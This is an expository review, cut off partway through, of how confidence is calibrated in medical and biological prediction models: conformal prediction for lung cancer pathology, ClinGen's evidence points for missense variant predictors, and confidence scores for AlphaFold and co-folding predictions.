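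Both approaches need to know which group a patient belongs to. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a version that works without this information, and notes that earlier methods often achieved fairness by producing much larger prediction sets.

### When new cases differ

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new patients differ from the calibration patients. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumour in tissue images from three clinics, then applied them to images from two others. The prediction sets contained the correct label less often than guaranteed. The guarantee also failed on images from the original clinics when the team changed only the proportion with tumour. Recalculating the cut-off with 1,000 images from the two new clinics restored the guarantee, but a hospital needs its own labelled cases to do that.

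If only the mix of patients has changed, developers can weight the calibration scores instead. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, half of the calibration scans come from infants and half from adults, but in practice only 5% of patients are infants. Developers therefore weight each infant's score by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and each adult's by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and set the cut-off at the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. This works if they know the new mix and a given scan still implies the same chances of disease. If the population changes gradually, they can give recent cases more weight, though the guarantee weakens in proportion to the remaining change.

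*Conformal risk control* replaces the error rate with another loss that shrinks as the set grows. For a program that outlines tumours on a scan, it can keep the average share of tumour missed below 10%.

The same ranking idea can detect out-of-scope inputs. Developers give each case in a group of ordinary cases a strangeness score, such as its distance from the training data. They use these scores to set a cut-off, and flag any new case that scores above it. If they choose a 5% error rate, the method will flag at most 5% of ordinary cases on average. It doesn't guarantee catching any particular share of strange cases, because that share depends on the score used.

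### Letting a model leave cases unanswered

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and a person or an experiment handles the other cases. Researchers evaluate the model by varying the threshold and plotting the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. A good model's error rate falls steadily as it answers fewer cases. Like AUROC, the curve depends on how the model's confidence ranks the cases, not on calibration.

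Many researchers use conformal prediction to judge confidence in a single case, accepting only prediction sets that contain a single answer. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology* (Olsson et al., 2022) applied this method to detecting cancer in prostate biopsies. Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors in 794 predictions. With it, the system made one error and flagged 175 predictions (22%) as unreliable.

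Mehrtens and colleagues call this a misuse, because the guarantee covers all sets together and not the single answers. The two error rates are linked:

error rate among answered cases = wrong single answers as a share of all cases / share of cases answered

If a model gives a single answer for only a third of patients, and 5% of all patients get a wrong single answer, then 15% of its single answers are wrong. In practice, single answers are often more accurate, as in the prostate study, because the network's confidence ranks cases well.

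They recommend choosing the threshold so that the error rate among answered cases is below a limit with high probability. This takes many labelled cases. Even if a model gets all 59 of its answered cases right, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 5%. Mehrtens and colleagues used 1,000 tissue images for calibration and found that leaving more than 40% of images unanswered did not raise the accuracy they could guarantee.

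### TRUECAM

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a system called TRUECAM. TRUECAM adds three components to an existing model that distinguishes the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on images of tissue slides. Because the images are very large, the model classifies small tiles and averages the results for each patient.

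- *A network that preserves distances.* A constraint on its layers keeps tiles that look different far apart inside the network. The last layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. It needs one run per tile and was five times as fast as dropout sampling.
- *Removal of ambiguous tiles.* The team sorted the training tiles into three clusters. One came mostly from adenocarcinomas, one mostly from squamous cell carcinomas, and the third from both. They discarded the third, which held two-thirds of all tiles, and retrained the network. On two slides that a pathologist checked, the discarded tiles showed features such as inflamed normal lung and dead tissue.
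- *Split conformal prediction.* If a patient's set contains both types, the case goes to a pathologist.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, preprint) mainly used 941 slides, one per patient, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American research collection. They trained 20 networks, each on a different random division of the data. For each network, they set aside 189 patients and split them 500 times into 100 for calibration and 89 for testing. The preprint gives average results for the test patients, and the last column is calculated from those averages.

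| Method | Right | Left to pathologist | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, always answers | 75.0 | 0 | 14.0 | 16% |
| Original network with conformal sets, 95% target | 53.6 | 31.7 | 3.7 | 6% |
| TRUECAM, 90% target | 79.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 8% |
| TRUECAM, 95% target | 70.7 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 5% |
| TRUECAM, 99% target | 32.0 | 56.3 | 0.7 | 2% |

Conformal prediction alone cut the original network's errors by 72% at the 95% target, the same reduction that Zhang and colleagues emphasise for TRUECAM. TRUECAM's other two components reduced the number of patients left to the pathologist from 32 to 15. Dropout sampling barely helped, leaving 31. At the 99% target, TRUECAM left most patients without an answer, and removing ambiguous tiles slightly increased their number.

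The team also applied the TCGA-trained networks to 416 patients from a second collection, CPTAC, using 100 of them to set a new cut-off. At the 95% target, TRUECAM answered for 69% of the other 316 patients, and 6% of those answers were wrong. The original network with conformal sets answered for only 32%, and 13% of those answers were wrong. Both met the 95% target, so meeting it is a poor measure of how often a pathologist would receive an answer and how often that answer would be wrong.

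For the out-of-scope test, the team mixed the lung cancer slides with an equal number from a set of 218 slides of normal lung tissue taken from near tumours. Neither cancer type is a correct answer for the normal slides. Without detection, the sets contained a correct answer for 47.7% of inputs. That figure mostly reflects the equal mix, since sets that are right for 95% of cancers and for no normal tissue are right for 47.5% overall. TRUECAM's best strangeness score, based on how low the network's probabilities were across a slide's tiles, separated the two kinds of slide with an AUROC of 0.960. A threshold that detected 98% of the normal slides raised the share of sets containing a correct answer to 93.1%, but it also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides.

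Zhang and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on known out-of-scope slides may not work on unexpected ones. They therefore add conformal risk control, which enlarges the prediction sets when more out-of-scope slides get through. This keeps the overall rate near 95%, but more patients get no definite answer. Detection worked better with UNI and CONCH, two newer models pretrained on large collections of tissue images, which had AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993.

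Nobody has yet tested how pathologists would use TRUECAM's answers, or how the cases it leaves to them would affect their work and their patients.

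## Turning variant scores into clinical evidence

To classify a DNA variant, geneticists usually combine a model's prediction with evidence from families, populations and laboratory experiments, so they need to know how much weight to give each score. ClinGen (the Clinical Genome Resource), a consortium that develops standards for interpreting genes and variants, has worked out these weights for missense variants, the amino-acid swaps that AlphaMissense scores.

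### Five classes and a points system

Laboratories sort variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. Doctors can't base treatment on a variant of uncertain significance, yet about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar are in that class, according to *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, a 2026 preprint by Chen, Fayer and colleagues.

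The rules come from the 2015 guideline, which the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) wrote together with the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The guideline lists the kinds of evidence that count, such as whether affected relatives also carry the variant, and grades their strength from Supporting to Very Strong. Statisticians later showed that these grades fit a simple use of Bayes' rule:

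odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often the evidence occurs with pathogenic variants than with benign ones. In ClinGen's version, each point multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by about 2.41, so adding points is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. The last column of the table assumes that 4.41% of variants are pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence.

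| Evidence that a variant is pathogenic | Points | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.41 | 10% |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.79 | 21% |
| Strong | 4 | 33.5 | 61% |
| Very Strong | 8 | 1,124 | 98% |

Evidence that a variant is benign receives negative points. According to teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026), a total of 0 to 5 points means uncertain significance, 6 to 9 means likely pathogenic, and 10 or more means pathogenic.

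The points system is due to become official in a new standard, version 4.0, which keeps the five classes. ACMG (2025) presented it at its annual meeting, but it was not yet in force in summer 2026. Until the final version appears, the 2015 guideline applies, with ClinGen's updates. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, describes a trial of the draft in clinical laboratories. ClinGen labels the calculator for that trial "not intended for clinical use". Some laboratories already count points, and the British guideline from ACGS (2024) includes a table of them.

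### How ClinGen calibrated the tools

Under the 2015 guideline, computer predictions counted only as Supporting evidence, and only if several tools agreed. The guideline didn't specify which tools to use or what score was high enough, so laboratories often relied on the developers' cut-offs. Agreement between tools was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because many tools use the same information.

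In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) replaced this rule with measured likelihood ratios for 13 tools. They started with missense variants that ClinVar listed as benign, likely benign, likely pathogenic or pathogenic at the end of 2019. They kept only rare variants and removed those with conflicting classifications and those known to be in the tools' training data, which left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes.

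ClinVar can't show how common pathogenic variants are, because laboratories submit the variants that interest them. The team therefore estimated this *prior* probability from gnomAD, a database of DNA from the general population. They repeatedly drew a known pathogenic variant and removed the most similar variant from the gnomAD set. Once the close matches ran out, the nearest remaining variant was much less similar. The team took the share removed by that point as its estimate, which was 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes, or odds of 0.0461.

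Next, the team calculated a *local* likelihood ratio around each score a tool had given. If 6% of the pathogenic variants and 1% of the benign ones have scores in a narrow window around 0.8, the likelihood ratio at 0.8 is 6, and the probability that such a variant is pathogenic is 22%. A tool's average performance above 0.8 would overstate the evidence for a variant at 0.81, because the average includes variants scoring 0.99, for which the evidence is much stronger. Each window had to contain at least 100 ClinVar variants and 3% of the gnomAD variants.

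With a window of that size, the estimated likelihood ratio can still be off by chance, so the team resampled the ClinVar variants 10,000 times and used the lower 95% confidence limit of the ratio instead of the estimate. The cut-off for Moderate evidence, for example, is the lowest score at which this limit is at least 5.79 and remains so for all higher scores. If the limit were 5 in the window above, the evidence would drop from Moderate to Supporting.

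Four tools (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) reached Strong evidence for pathogenic variants and at least Moderate evidence for benign ones. The cut-offs laboratories had been using performed poorly. CADD's developers recommended a cut-off of 20, but that score turned out to be Moderate evidence that a variant is *benign*, and the cut-off flagged 65% of the gnomAD variants as damaging.

The team then tested its new cut-offs on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar in 2020. The evidence for pathogenic variants was at least as strong as the grades required, except that one tool, PhyloP, narrowly missed the Moderate level.

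The prior is more open to dispute. An earlier version of the framework assumed 10%, based on experience with clinical testing, and *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* still uses that figure to calibrate AlphaMissense and ESM1b. With a prior of 10%, Strong evidence needs a likelihood ratio of only about 19, so a variant with a ratio of 20 would count as Strong under that prior but not under the lower one. The lower prior is more cautious, and probably too cautious for patients whose symptoms already point to a particular gene.

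### One variant from prior to posterior

Suppose a rare missense variant has an AlphaMissense score of 0.95. Under ClinGen's calibration, that score counts as Moderate evidence, with a likelihood ratio of at least 5.79. Suppose also that a laboratory experiment shows the altered protein doesn't work, and that this result counts as Strong evidence.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability | Total points |
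|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | 0.046 | 4.4% | 0 |
| AlphaMissense score of 0.95 | 5.79 | 0.267 | 21% | 2 |
| Laboratory experiment | 33.5 | 8.96 | 90% | 6 |

The variant is now likely pathogenic. If its score had been 0.70, which earns no points, the experiment alone would have raised the probability to 61%, and the variant would have stayed uncertain.

An AlphaMissense score of 0.95 leads to a probability of 21%, even though EMBL-EBI tells users to read the scores as probabilities. Much of the gap comes from prevalence. If half the variants in a calibration set are pathogenic, a 95% probability corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. In a group where only 4.41% are pathogenic, the same ratio gives a probability of 47%. The 21% is even lower because it is the minimum for the whole Moderate band, which starts at 0.906, and because ClinGen uses the lower confidence limit.

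### AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY

In 2025, Bergquist and colleagues applied the same method to three newer tools: AlphaMissense, the protein language model ESM1b, and the version of VARITY trained on rare variants. The table shows the score at which each grade of evidence for a pathogenic variant begins, with REVEL for comparison. Variants with lower ESM1b scores are more likely to be pathogenic.

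| Tool | Supporting | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 0.792 | 0.906 | 0.990 |
| ESM1b | −10.7 | −12.2 | −24.0 |
| VARITY | 0.675 | 0.842 | 0.965 |
| REVEL | 0.644 | 0.773 | 0.932 |

A score at the cut-off of −7.5 that ESM1b's developers recommend provides no usable evidence in either direction, and neither does a score at AlphaMissense's cut-off of 0.564. AlphaMissense also labels variants that score below 0.34 "likely benign", but only scores of 0.169 or lower provide evidence that a variant is benign.

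All three tools reached the Strong grade, but ESM1b's threshold for it, a score of −24 or lower, was untested because none of the 2020 test variants scored that low. In the Strong range, AlphaMissense and VARITY had higher likelihood ratios than the four older tools, but few variants scored that high, so the difference may be due to chance. AlphaMissense gave evidence of pathogenicity, of any strength, to 12.5% of gnomAD variants, compared with 13.3% for REVEL. This could mean fewer false alarms, but AlphaMissense's developers had used gnomAD variants as examples of harmless ones, which would lower the figure anyway. Bergquist and colleagues call the gains over the older tools modest at best. They tried to calibrate a fourth tool, EVE, but it had no scores for about half of the benign variants.

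Some geneticists worried that the new rules would produce too much Strong evidence. Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*, using the four older tools on the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The typical patient had about 75 rare missense variants in disease genes. One of these reached Strong, three to five reached Moderate, and more than half had evidence of being benign. Strong evidence from a predictor counts for only four points, so a variant with no other evidence that it causes disease remains uncertain.

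The effect on classifications is correspondingly small. In *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, Dubé, Kim and colleagues (2026) took variants that a children's hospital in Toronto had already reported and replaced the original computer evidence with calibrated evidence from eight tools. Across the tools, a median of 5% of the uncertain variants changed class. VARITY reclassified the most, about 7%, and no uncertain variant became pathogenic outright. The study used the 2015 rules for combining evidence, so the effect could differ under a points system.

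### Genes differ

ClinGen uses the same cut-offs for every gene, although a tool may separate pathogenic from benign variants well in one gene and poorly in another. Genes also differ in how many changes they tolerate. Chen and colleagues estimated the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic separately for 648 genes and found values from almost zero to 32%. With a likelihood ratio of 5.79, ClinGen's general prior gives a 21% probability that the variant is pathogenic, a prior of 32% gives 73%, and a prior of 1% gives 6%.

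In *MSH2*, a gene linked to hereditary bowel cancer, REVEL's evidence under the general cut-offs supported the correct class for only 53% of the variants whose class was known. Cut-offs calculated for *MSH2* alone raised this to 93%.

Most genes have too few known variants for gene-specific calibration. Chen and colleagues calibrated scores for 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease, by choosing among 11 methods according to how much data each gene had. The gene-specific cut-offs matched the expected likelihood ratios at least as well as the general ones in 75 of 101 genes for REVEL and 64 of 98 for AlphaMissense, though the AlphaMissense result could be due to chance. The 132 genes matter more than their number suggests because they have a median of 565 uncertain missense variants per gene in ClinVar, compared with 28 for a typical disease gene.

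For another 2,637 genes, the team pooled protein domains (the distinct structural parts of a protein) from different genes if a tool's scores were distributed similarly in them. For REVEL, pooling raised the share of benign variants with correct evidence by 8.5 percentage points, but it lowered the share of pathogenic variants with correct evidence by 11.4 points, and 3.2% more of the pathogenic variants got evidence of being benign. A laboratory most worried about missing a disease-causing variant might reasonably keep the general cut-offs for these genes.

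In setting out ClinGen's position, Pejaver and colleagues recommended general cut-offs for most situations but endorsed separate ones for a gene or domain when the data support them.

### Circular data and double counting

A tool's calibration looks better than it should if the calibration variants were also used to train the tool, or if the laboratories that classified them in ClinVar had consulted a predictor. Removing the training variants fixes only the first problem. In the second, the "true" class itself partly reflects the score. Stenton and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration assumes predictors played no major role in those classifications. This is fairly plausible for variants classified under the 2015 rules, under which predictors could count for only one point. It will become less plausible as laboratories start giving predictors up to four points. Both ClinGen teams have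 asked laboratories to record which tool and version they used.

Chen and colleagues tested for circularity using variants that had a definite class without any computational evidence. They could identify these variants because ClinGen's expert panels publish every piece of evidence behind their classifications. In 16 genes with at least ten such variants, REVEL's gene-specific evidence agreed with the class for 83–100% of the variants. It did at least as well as the general cut-offs in 12 of those genes. The pooled domains had no clear advantage in a similar test, improving on the general cut-offs in 7 of 14 genes.

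The team also took 787 variants from 23 genes and replaced the panels' computer evidence with its own. The number of uncertain variants fell from 135 to 103, and none switched between pathogenic and benign. These results don't show that the new classifications of previously uncertain variants are correct.

Double counting is a separate problem, because adding points is valid only if each piece of evidence contributes something new. The guideline gives Moderate evidence to a variant in a critical part of a protein, but predictors also tend to score such variants highly, because evolution has preserved those parts. A variant with Strong evidence from a predictor and Moderate evidence from its location would have six points and count as likely pathogenic, even though both may rest on the same fact. Pejaver and colleagues therefore cap the two together at Strong, or four points, which leaves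 the variant classified as uncertain. The cap is a rule of thumb, and they say finding the right limit will take further analysis.

For the same reason, ClinGen's teams did not calibrate tools that use a variant's population frequency, since laboratories already count rarity as separate evidence.

Laboratories must also choose their tool before they see its scores. Someone who runs four tools and reports the most alarming result will overstate the evidence, even if each tool is well calibrated. *P-KNN* avoids this problem by calibrating several tools together. It finds the known variants whose scores across all the tools are most similar to the new variant's, then calculates what share of them are pathogenic. In a comparison of 13 tools, this gave better-calibrated probabilities and stronger evidence than BayesDel, the best single tool.

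### Ranking predictors by evidence

Developers still mostly compare predictors by AUROC. *Clinical evidence yield as a framework for evaluating computational predictors* (Shang, Badonyi and Marsh, 2026) proposes ranking them instead by *mean evidence strength*, which summarises how much evidence a tool provides across pathogenic and benign missense variants after calibration for each gene. The paper applies this measure to 12 predictors in 367 disease genes, and to 15 datasets from laboratory experiments that measure the effects of many variants at once.

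The two rankings disagreed. Some predictors with similar AUROCs differed substantially in how much evidence they provided, and several with a high AUROC provided rather little. The experiments had lower AUROCs but high mean evidence strength. The predictor CPT-1 ranked first on the new measure and provided Moderate or stronger evidence for the largest share of ClinVar's uncertain variants.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two tools score a large number of variants, half of them pathogenic. Tool A scores 40% of the pathogenic variants above all the benign ones and 40% of the benign variants below all the pathogenic ones, and gives all the remaining variants the same score. Tool B uses only two scores, and gives the higher one to 82% of the pathogenic variants and 18% of the benign ones.

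| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Variants with Strong evidence | 40% | 0 |
| Variants with Supporting evidence | 0 | 100% |
| Variants with no evidence | 60% | 0 |
| Average points, ignoring direction | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Tool A would settle more cases, because one point seldom changes a variant's class.

Mean evidence strength is closer to what a laboratory needs, but it measures how much evidence a tool provides, not whether that evidence is correct. A calibration method that exaggerates likelihood ratios would raise every tool's mean evidence strength. Shang and colleagues used a calibration method called acmgscaler. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own method, which came closer to the expected likelihood ratios in more genes for all three tools they tested. A laboratory choosing a predictor would need that kind of check alongside the new ranking.

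## Confidence scores in protein structure prediction

A structure predictor outputs a position for every atom in a protein, and some positions can be right while others are wrong. Developers therefore attach several confidence scores to each predicted structure. The scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, so users easily mistake them for probabilities.

A protein is a chain of amino acids (*residues*) that folds into a shape, and working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of residues, often within minutes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median error along the protein's backbone in a blind test in 2020 was 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. AlphaFold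 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other proteins, DNA and small molecules such as drugs.

### pLDDT, predicted aligned error and ipTM

*pLDDT* (predicted local distance difference test) estimates the local accuracy of each residue in a predicted structure. It is a prediction of the residue's LDDT, which compares the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted structure with the same distances in an experimental structure. Developers have the experimental structure during training, so they can calculate each residue's true LDDT and train a small part of the network to predict it.

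Jumper and colleagues checked the result on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was

true LDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with an average pLDDT of 90 therefore had a true score of about 89 on average. Individual chains scattered around the line, with a correlation of 0.76. *Fold or flop*, a 2026 assessment of AlphaFold predictions, gives the usual bands: very high (90 and above), high (70 to 90), low (50 to 70) and very low (below 50). It also stresses that pLDDT covers only local accuracy. Two parts of a protein can each have a pLDDT of 95 even when the prediction positions them incorrectly relative to each other.

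*Predicted aligned error* (PAE) covers relative position. To find the true error for residues *i* and *j*, researchers lay the predicted structure over the experimental one so that residue *i* matches, then measure how far residue *j* is from where it should be. The network learns to give a probability to each of 64 ranges of this distance, each 0.5 Å wide. If range *b* has probability *p*_b and midpoint *d*_b, then

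PAE = Σ *p*_b × *d*_b

The last range includes everything above 32 Å, so a PAE close to 32 Å means only that the error is large.

AlphaFold 3 had to learn these confidence scores differently. It builds a structure by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, but it is trained on single steps, so there is no finished structure to check. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) therefore also generate complete structures during training, using fewer and larger steps, and train the confidence scores on the errors in those structures.

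*ipTM* (interface predicted TM-score) summarises how well a prediction places the chains of a complex relative to each other. For each residue *i*, with *n* residues in the other chains, the calculation turns every aligned error into a number between 0 and 1 and takes the average. The best average is the score:

ipTM = max over *i* of (1 / *n*) Σ 1 / (1 + (PAE / *d*₀)²)

The scale *d*₀ grows with the length of the proteins. (AlphaFold averages over all 64 distance ranges instead of using PAE itself, with similar results.) An ipTM of 0.8 is thus an estimate of structural similarity, not an 80% chance that the complex is right.

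Because the average covers whole chains, ipTM also falls when the proteins have floppy (disordered) regions that play no part in binding. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, showed this with KRAS and a part of RAF1, which bind each other. ipTM was 0.9 with only the folded parts as input and 0.59 after he added 120 disordered residues to each chain. The highest-scoring residue then had values of about 0.9 with the folded 59% of KRAS and about 0.2 with the disordered 41%, which averages to 0.61.

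Dunbrack's alternative, *ipSAE*, averages only over residue pairs with a PAE below a cut-off, and calculates *d*₀ from the number of residues that pass. With the cut-off alone, RAF1 and the protein RIPK1, which are not known to bind, scored 0.46 because a few residue pairs had a low PAE by chance. Only 75 residues passed, so the second change lowered *d*₀ from 11.75 to 3.05. An error of 5 Å then counted as 0.27 instead of 0.85, and the pair's score dropped to 0.04. In a test on 40 real pairs and 70 random ones, ipSAE separated the two groups better than ipTM did.

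None of these scores measures how tightly two molecules bind. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) compared how well different scores separated binders from non-binders among molecules that chemists had already tested against three proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence did this less well than the scores of conventional docking software, which fits a molecule into a given protein structure.

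### Turning ipTM into a probability

Abramson and colleagues call AlphaFold 3's confidence measures "well calibrated with accuracy". Their plots show that accuracy rises with confidence, which is weaker than statistical calibration. Laboratories nevertheless select complexes by fixed cut-offs. *AlphaFold‐driven discovery of oxysterol‐binding protein‐related protein‐phosphoinositide 3‐, 4‐, and 5‐phosphatase interactions*, from April 2026, treats an ipTM of 0.75 or more as high confidence and 0.60 to 0.75 as intermediate. Such cut-offs give no estimate of how many of the selected complexes will be correct.

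Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, set out to supply that estimate. They judged each prediction by DockQ, a standard score from 0 to 1 for how well a predicted interface matches the experimental one. A DockQ of 0.23 is acceptable, 0.49 is medium quality and 0.80 is high quality. For each of these limits *t* they fitted a separate curve by isotonic regression:

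*g*ₜ(ipTM) = estimated probability that DockQ ≥ *t*

The study used three datasets. The first had AlphaFold 3 predictions of antibodies bound to their targets, with 269,105 predictions for 7,045 complexes used to fit the curves and 62,681 predictions for 1,257 later complexes used to test them. The second had 5,496 predictions for 1,922 protein complexes of many kinds, made with an older version, AlphaFold-Multimer. The third had 304 complexes from the AlphaFold Database (AFDB). The table gives the expected calibration error.

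| Data and score | DockQ ≥ 0.23 | DockQ ≥ 0.49 | DockQ ≥ 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies, raw ipTM | 0.146 | 0.191 | 0.334 |
| Antibodies, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| General complexes, raw ipTM | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.443 |
| General complexes, recalibrated | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| AFDB, raw ipTM | 0.102 | 0.092 | 0.309 |
| AFDB, curve from general complexes | 0.116 | 0.163 | 0.081 |

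In the first two datasets, raw ipTM ranked the predictions well, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.94. But fewer complexes pass a strict limit than a lenient one, so a single score cannot equal the probability of passing each of the three limits. A laboratory that treats ipTM as the probability of a high-quality interface will expect far too many successes.

Training a score to predict DockQ directly does not solve this. One such score, pDockQ2, ranked the antibody predictions slightly better than ipTM at every limit, but its calibration error at the lowest limit was 0.193. A predicted DockQ of 0.5 can describe a complex certain to score about 0.5, or one equally likely to score 0 or 1. The chance of exceeding 0.80 is close to zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

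The team applied the curves from the general complexes to AFDB without refitting them (last two rows of the table). The curves did worse than raw ipTM at the acceptable and medium limits and better only at the strictest limit.

Refitting the curves took few labelled examples. At the strictest limit, curves fitted to as few as five AFDB complexes clearly beat raw ipTM. At the other two limits, where raw ipTM was less wrong, calibration error improved from about 30 complexes, and the Brier score improved more slowly. For antibodies, 50 labelled models improved both measures at every limit, and going beyond 500 to 1,000 added little. Sagadinov and colleagues warn that models of the same complex resemble each other, so sample size should be counted in different complexes rather than models.

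The study covers only proteins that bind each other. The AFDB benchmark also contained 367 controls, such as pairs that do not interact, but the team left them out because DockQ requires a true complex for comparison. A biologist who screens thousands of pairs to find which ones bind should expect a lower success rate than these curves show.

The advantage of ipSAE also depended on the dataset. It ranked the AFDB complexes best, with an AUROC of 0.911 at the lowest limit, compared with 0.886 for ipTM. On the antibodies, it reached only 0.754, compared with 0.927 for ipTM.

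### Agreement among repeated predictions

A small molecule that binds a protein is called a *ligand*, and its position and shape in the protein are its *pose*. *Co-folding* models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together. Each run starts from different random noise and can produce a different pose, so users often generate 25 poses and keep the one with the highest confidence.

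*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic et al., 2026) tested this habit on seven co-folding models and 13,396 sets of 25 poses. A pose counted as correct if its atoms had a root-mean-square distance (RMSD) of less than 2 Å from their experimental positions and it reproduced the contacts with the protein well. The pose with the highest ipTM was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random pick from the same 25.

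That comparison understates how useful ipTM is for choosing a pose. In about three-quarters of the sets, the 25 poses were all correct or all wrong, so the choice made no difference. In the mixed sets, choosing by ipTM gave a correct pose 61.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for choosing at random. The gain is still small, and it doesn't show which sets to trust. When ipTM was used to predict whether a set's top-ranked pose was correct, its average AUROC was 0.757.

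Broster and colleagues did better by ignoring the confidence scores and measuring how closely the 25 poses agree. Their *CORE Score* (Concentration of Repeated Ensembles) takes each pose *i* and finds the distances δ to its three closest neighbours in the set. It caps each distance at *T* = 2 Å. With *N* poses,

CORE = 1 − (1 / 3*N*) Σᵢ Σₘ min(δᵢₘ, *T*) / *T*

where *m* runs over the three neighbours. Some made-up sets of 25 show how it behaves:

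| Poses | CORE Score |
|---|---|
| One group, each pose 0.2 Å from its three closest neighbours | 0.90 |
| A group of 20 with neighbours at 0.4 Å, and 5 isolated poses | 0.64 |
| 25 isolated poses | 0 |
| Two groups of 12 and 13, far apart, with neighbours at 0.2 Å | 0.90 |

The CORE Score had an average AUROC of 0.866. When sets were sorted by CORE Score, 96.1% of top-ranked poses were correct in the highest tenth and 5.8% in the lowest. When sets were sorted by ipTM, the figures were 92.1% and 27.3%. The difference between the two scores was much larger in the lowest tenth, so agreement is most useful for deciding which predictions to discard.

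Agreement between runs helps identify correct poses because wrong poses can differ in many ways. If a model has learned enough to determine the pose, every run ends in nearly the same place; otherwise, the random starting noise has more influence and the runs scatter. The average distance between two poses was 0.30 Å in the sets that were entirely correct and 3.11 Å in those that were entirely wrong. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a correct pose, since 25 poses that are all close to the true one must be close to each other. The score works because wrong poses usually scatter, although nothing in the definition requires them to.

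The exact formula matters less, since the simple average distance between poses had an AUROC of 0.848. This average would also detect the last case in the table, where the runs are split between two incompatible answers but the CORE Score is as high as for a single group.

Repeated runs, like any ensemble, cannot reveal an error that they all share. For example, Abramson and colleagues report that the protein cereblon is open when empty and closed when it holds a ligand, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape either way. Ten overlaid predictions of the empty protein were all closed. A correct model can also get a low CORE Score, because some ligands really do move between several positions and a model that reproduced this movement would score low. The CORE Score is not a probability, so a laboratory that wants to know how many of its chosen poses will prove correct would have to calibrate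 it on complexes like its own.

### High pLDDT and the effects of mutations

Geneticists might hope to judge a missense variant by predicting the mutated protein's structure and looking for damage. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) tests whether AlphaFold 3 correctly predicts the structural changes that mutations cause. The study uses 6,967 pairs of a normal protein and a version with one amino acid swapped, all with experimental structures. Repeated experiments on the same protein give slightly different structures, so the study requires at least five structures of each normal protein and divides the change at the mutated site by the variation among them.

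The correlation between predicted and observed change was about 0.55 over all mutations, but only about 0.2 for the mutations that deformed the protein most. The predicted mutant structures tended to resemble the normal protein, so they were good guesses for most mutations, which change the structure little, but poor guesses for the important ones that change it a lot.

When Liu and colleagues kept only structures with a pLDDT of 90 or more, accuracy for the strongly deforming mutations did not improve, and the correlation fell even faster as the deformations grew. This is consistent with the close fit between pLDDT and LDDT that Jumper and colleagues found, because a prediction that copies the normal protein can have nearly all its local distances right and still miss the small shift that the mutation causes. A geneticist who sees a pLDDT of 95 for the mutated protein therefore learns very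 little about whether the variant does damage.

The correlation was even lower for 181 mutants with no exact match in AlphaFold 3's training data, and it was negative for the largest deformations. Boltz-2, a later model with a similar design, gave similar results on the full dataset.

### Physically impossible predictions

Software can detect some prediction errors without an experiment. The program PoseBusters checks whether a predicted ligand has physically possible bond geometry and energy and whether it collides with the protein. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) ran PoseBusters on predictions from AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

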